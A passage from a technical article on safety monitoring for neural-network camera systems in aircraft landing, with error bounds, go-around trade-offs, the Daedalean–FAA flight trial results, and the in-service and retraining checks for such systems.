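| Degraded | Frames are missing or fail a check, but the position predicted from earlier frames is still within its limits | The approach continues on the prediction for a few seconds, but not below the decision height |
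| Rejected | An error bound exceeds its limit, another instrument disagrees, the runway is occupied, or the degraded state lasts too long | If the runway is clear, another approved instrument takes over or the pilot lands by eye; otherwise the aircraft goes around |

One failed check should be enough to leave the usable state. A majority vote can work among instruments that measure the same position, but not among checks for different faults. For example, a good fit to the runway's geometry doesn't make up for a picture that is two seconds old. Requiring every check to pass does cause more false alarms. If six checks each wrongly reject a different one in 1,000 approaches, together they wrongly reject about one in 167.

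How long the system may rely on a prediction depends on what went wrong. If glare hides the runway, the last position is still sound, and the inertial unit can carry it forward. With an initial sideways error bound of 7 m and a possible speed error of 0.5 m per second, the bound reaches the 12 m limit after 10 seconds. If the satellite receiver and the camera give conflicting positions, the camera's error may have begun earlier, and a prediction would carry that error forward. The system should then reject the position immediately.

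Returning to the usable state should take longer than leaving it. The tracker that Balduzzi and colleagues describe locks on to a runway only after n consecutive detections. If the network misses the runway in a fraction p of frames, the average wait in frames is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

For p = 5% and n = 5, the average wait is 5.84 frames, or about one second at their rate of 6 frames a second. Five frames are weak evidence because the errors of their pose network stayed correlated for about 3 seconds. Requiring 18 good frames, which span 3 seconds, raises the average wait to about 5 seconds. An aircraft at 70 knots on a 3° slope descends 9 m in that time. Near the ground there is no time to wait, so a rejection at or below the decision height should be final.

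### Keeping the monitor simpler than the network

Paul and colleagues explain that a network can't be its own safeguard because it may give a wrong answer on an image that is within the operating conditions but unlike any it was trained on. No requirement on the network can rule this out. In their safety argument, engineers must therefore address every identified failure through requirements on either the network and its input filter or the equipment that receives the output. Developers can certify that equipment under existing standards such as DO-178C.

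Simple logic is also much easier to test. An engineer can check all 768 combinations of a monitor with eight yes-or-no inputs and three states, but can't check every combination of the roughly 150,000 values in the network's input. If the monitor were a second large network, developers would have the same difficulty proving that it works, and EASA's present limit of level C would apply to both networks.

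The monitor still depends partly on the network, because it uses the standard deviations that the network outputs. A designer can reduce this dependence by setting a minimum standard deviation, based on test results, that the monitor uses whenever the network outputs a smaller one.

The fallback must work without the camera. A go-around requires engine power, attitude, airspeed and altitude, but the aircraft can begin one without knowing exactly where the runway is. In the German C2Land project, engineers planned the go-around manoeuvres as waypoints before the flight, so the aircraft didn't have to work out a path in an emergency. The runway-steering system of Paul and colleagues has no such fallback after touchdown, so even if it correctly rejected unfamiliar images from all three cameras, the aircraft would have no steering data.

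### One approach, from 2 km to the decision height

On a 3° path that crosses the threshold at 15 m, an aircraft 2 km from the threshold is 120 m up. It reaches a 200 ft (61 m) decision height 0.88 km from the threshold. At 70 knots, it reaches that height after 31 seconds and crosses the threshold 24 seconds later. At 140 knots, both times halve.

The table compares illustrative alert limits with the error bounds that Bruvik and colleagues simulated for 2 km. The sideways limit is 12 m, as derived earlier. The height limit is 10 m, and the distance limit is 190 m, which has the same effect on a 3° path as 10 m of height.

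| | Alert limit | Bound with orientation supplied | Bound when the solver finds orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 12 m | About 2.5 m | 24 to 52 m |
| Height | 10 m | About 6 m | 24 to 52 m |
| Distance | 190 m | Under 140 m | Over 700 m |
| Decision | | Usable | Rejected |

With the orientation supplied, the approach continues, but the margin is smaller than it appears in the table because the simulation treated the supplied angles as exact. If the heading has a standard deviation of 0.05°, bounding this error with the same probability as the corner noise adds almost 10 m to the sideways bound at 2 km, bringing the total to about 12 m, right at the limit. At the decision height, the same uncertainty adds only about 4 m.

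Haze could also change the decision. The bounds are proportional to the corner noise, so if haze doubled the noise from 1 to 2 pixels, the height bound would rise to about 12 m and the distance bound to nearly 280 m. Both exceed their limits, so the system would have to reject the position even though the sideways bound would still be only 5 m.

Without a supplied orientation, the distance bound is still about 415 m at the decision height, by the formula given earlier. After the rejection at 2 km, the crew have half a minute to switch to ILS or satellite guidance, or to find the runway by eye, so the rejection isn't an emergency. If they have none of these at the decision height, they must go around.

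### What an unnecessary go-around costs

A go-around is a normal manoeuvre, but it involves suddenly increasing power, changing pitch and reconfiguring the aircraft close to the ground. The aircraft must then make another approach and still faces the risks of landing. In March 2016, a Flydubai Boeing 737 crashed at Rostov-on-Don while going around for the second time, killing all 62 people aboard.

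False alarms alone can therefore exceed the allowed rate of fatal accidents. If one go-around in a million ended in a fatal accident (an assumed figure), the 1.8% false-alarm rate calculated earlier would cause 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per approach, 18 times the 10⁻⁹ allowed for a catastrophe. A false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ per approach would cause 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible.

This doesn't justify ignoring an alarm in flight. If following a wrong position would be fatal, going around is safer whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds one in a million. The designer has to reduce false alarms beforehand.

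### What a supervising pilot can notice

A pilot at the decision height is a fairly good check on sideways position but a poor one on height. From 61 m up and 12 m to one side, the centreline appears tilted by about 11° from the vertical, which is hard to miss. A height error of 6 m, however, changes the angle down to the touchdown point only from 3.0° to 3.3°.

A faster approach also leaves the pilot less time to correct an error. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to notice a 12 m sideways error and react, an aircraft at 70 knots has 19 seconds left before the threshold and can correct the error by moving sideways at an average of 0.6 m per second. At 140 knots, it has 7 seconds left and must average 1.7 m per second, then straighten out, so going around would often be the better choice. A pilot who has watched hundreds of correct approaches may take longer than 5 seconds to notice and react.

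The display helps a pilot catch only some errors. A pilot can see if the drawn outline misses the runway, but not if the runway width in the database is wrong. In an automatic landing with nobody on board, the monitor has to catch all of these errors, including any that a pilot would have noticed through the window.

### The FAA and Daedalean flights

Daedalean demonstrated its system in Florida on 31 March 2021, on a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing and FAA observers aboard. The aircraft flew 18 approaches over two flights, plus a final landing at the end of each flight. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), which reproduces the company's press release, one aim was to assess the system as a backup for when GPS fails.

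| Runway | Earlier approaches used in training | Approaches and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4, clear day | Guidance from about 3.5 km on the first; runway lost for a few seconds in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4, clear day | Guidance on two; none on the other two, with a parallel runway in view |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3, low sun and severe glare | Performed well, including in sharp turns |
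| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7, fading light | Guidance from about 2.6 km, shrinking with the light but always above 1.9 km |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings, one by day and one in low light | Guidance by day on an 8° slope; runway not detected in low light |

The table follows the main text of the report by Balduzzi and colleagues. The report's appendix assigns some events to different approaches and describes a more serious failure. On two approaches of the second flight, the system locked on to something outside the runway, and on at least the first of these it gave wrong guidance. They rate this failure as major for a pilot and catastrophic for an automatic landing. The check for unfamiliar images was switched off that day because it wasn't finished. They say the later version easily recognises the situation and withholds guidance, but this claim concerns a known failure and isn't based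 on new flights.

Other failures had simpler causes. The onboard computer could search for the runway only every 1.4 seconds, so during sharp turns the runway moved away from its predicted position. On the two approaches without guidance at Vero Beach, the system correctly withheld guidance because its uncertainty was too high. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. FAA pilots also reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera's fixed aperture and 5 ms exposure limit made its pictures darker than the pilots' view.

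The position errors are less certain than the failures because the team used ordinary GPS as the reference, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 m. On the first approach, the system's estimates stayed within 0.3° of GPS for most of the way. The team measured lateral angles from a point 2 km beyond the threshold, so 0.3° is about 16 m sideways when the aircraft is 1 km before the threshold. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the system meets a 12 m limit. A new trial would need a survey-grade satellite receiver, accurate to centimetres, to test this.

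The evidence about unfamiliar runways is also limited, consisting of seven approaches to two parallel runways at one airport. The press release says that the system detected an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 km away, but detecting a runway is easier than measuring the aircraft's position relative to it, and the specified guidance starts at 3.7 km.

### Other trials

AIN (2019) described the C2Land tests of vision-assisted automatic landing in a Diamond DA42, a light twin-engine aircraft. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich wanted to show how advanced autopilots could work in general aviation, including at runways without an ILS.

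Airbus applied the idea to airliners in its Autonomous Taxi, Takeoff and Landing project (ATTOL), which equipped a test aircraft with extra sensors, computers and actuators. In June 2020, Airbus announced that the project had finished after more than 500 flights. About 450 of them collected video, and six tested autonomous flight, with five take-offs and landings each. Thirty landings without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. In January 2023, the subsidiary Airbus UpNext announced tests of a successor, DragonFly, on an A350-1000. The tests covered automatic landing, help with taxiing and automatic diversion if the crew become incapacitated.

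More recent published evidence includes recordings, such as the real approach images used in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, as well as demonstrations. Recordings are better for measuring corner errors, but they don't show how an autopilot or a pilot responds to those errors.

### What a short trial can and can't find

A trial is good at finding common problems. If a fault affects one approach in ten, 18 approaches have an 85% chance of revealing it. If it affects one in 100, the chance is 17%, and at one in 100,000 it is practically zero. Eighteen faultless approaches would have shown only that the failure rate was below 15%. With two false locks in 18, the rate could be as high as 31% under similar conditions.

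The more useful result is a list of causes, all found in two flights: parallel runways, a wrong runway width in the database and bridges that look like runways. Engineers can turn each into a simulator test with thousands of variations, which would add much more than flying the same 18 approaches again. They can use the flight recordings to check whether the simulator reproduces what happened.

### Watching the system in service

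Rare failures may appear only after a fleet starts using the system. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, continuous safety assessment in service would support an AI traffic-detection system that EASA expected might be certified in early 2026. Such an assessment of a landing camera depends on what data the aircraft records.

Recording everything is impractical. At one byte per pixel and 30 frames a second, the example camera produces about 22 GB in a 60-second approach, while colour crops of 224 × 224 pixels take about 0.27 GB. An aircraft could save the crops from every approach, together with:

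- the corner positions, their standard deviations, the residuals and the error bounds
- each change of state and the check that caused it
- the positions from other instruments and any action by the pilot
- the versions of the network, the software and the runway database

The system could save full frames around each rejection and from a random sample of normal approaches. The random sample is needed because an error that passes every check triggers no recording. Analysts need to compare some apparently good approaches with an accurate reference to find such errors.

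A single confirmed position error beyond the alert limit without a warning should trigger an immediate review. Rejections need a statistical threshold because some are normal. If a fleet makes 10,000 approaches a month and the system normally rejects one in 1,000, analysts should expect about 10 rejections a month. Reviewing any month with 20 or more would cause a needless review about once in 290 months and would catch a tripling of the rate 98% of the time. Analysts should also track rejections for each runway. If an airport repaints a runway and the system then rejects 5 of 50 approaches there, the fleet total would rise to only about 15, below the threshold, even though the rejection rate for that runway is 100 times the normal rate.

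### Approving a retrained network

Developers will want to train the network on the failures that these records reveal, but retraining produces a new network that can perform worse in conditions the old one handled well. Paul and colleagues report an example from simulated runway steering. A network trained only on overcast images had a mean squared error of 1.2 in overcast and 78 at night. Training the same design on all four lighting conditions reduced the night error to 16 but raised the overcast error to 2.7, an increase that a test on night images alone would have missed.

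The developers therefore have to repeat the whole test programme, including the tests on the aircraft's own hardware, not just the cases that prompted the change. They must remove any recorded landing used for retraining from the test set. They must also recalibrate the standard deviations and re-estimate the corner fault rate, because the error bounds depend on both. If the monitor is separate and unchanged, its software doesn't need a new approval, although its thresholds may need one.

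Before the new network guides an aircraft, the fleet can run it alongside the old one without letting it affect the flight. If the two differ noticeably on one approach in 1,000, a month of 10,000 approaches would give analysts 10 cases to examine. This comparison can't reveal errors that both networks make, and such errors are likely when the networks share most of their training images. The analysts therefore still need an independent position reference for a sample of the approaches on which the networks agree.
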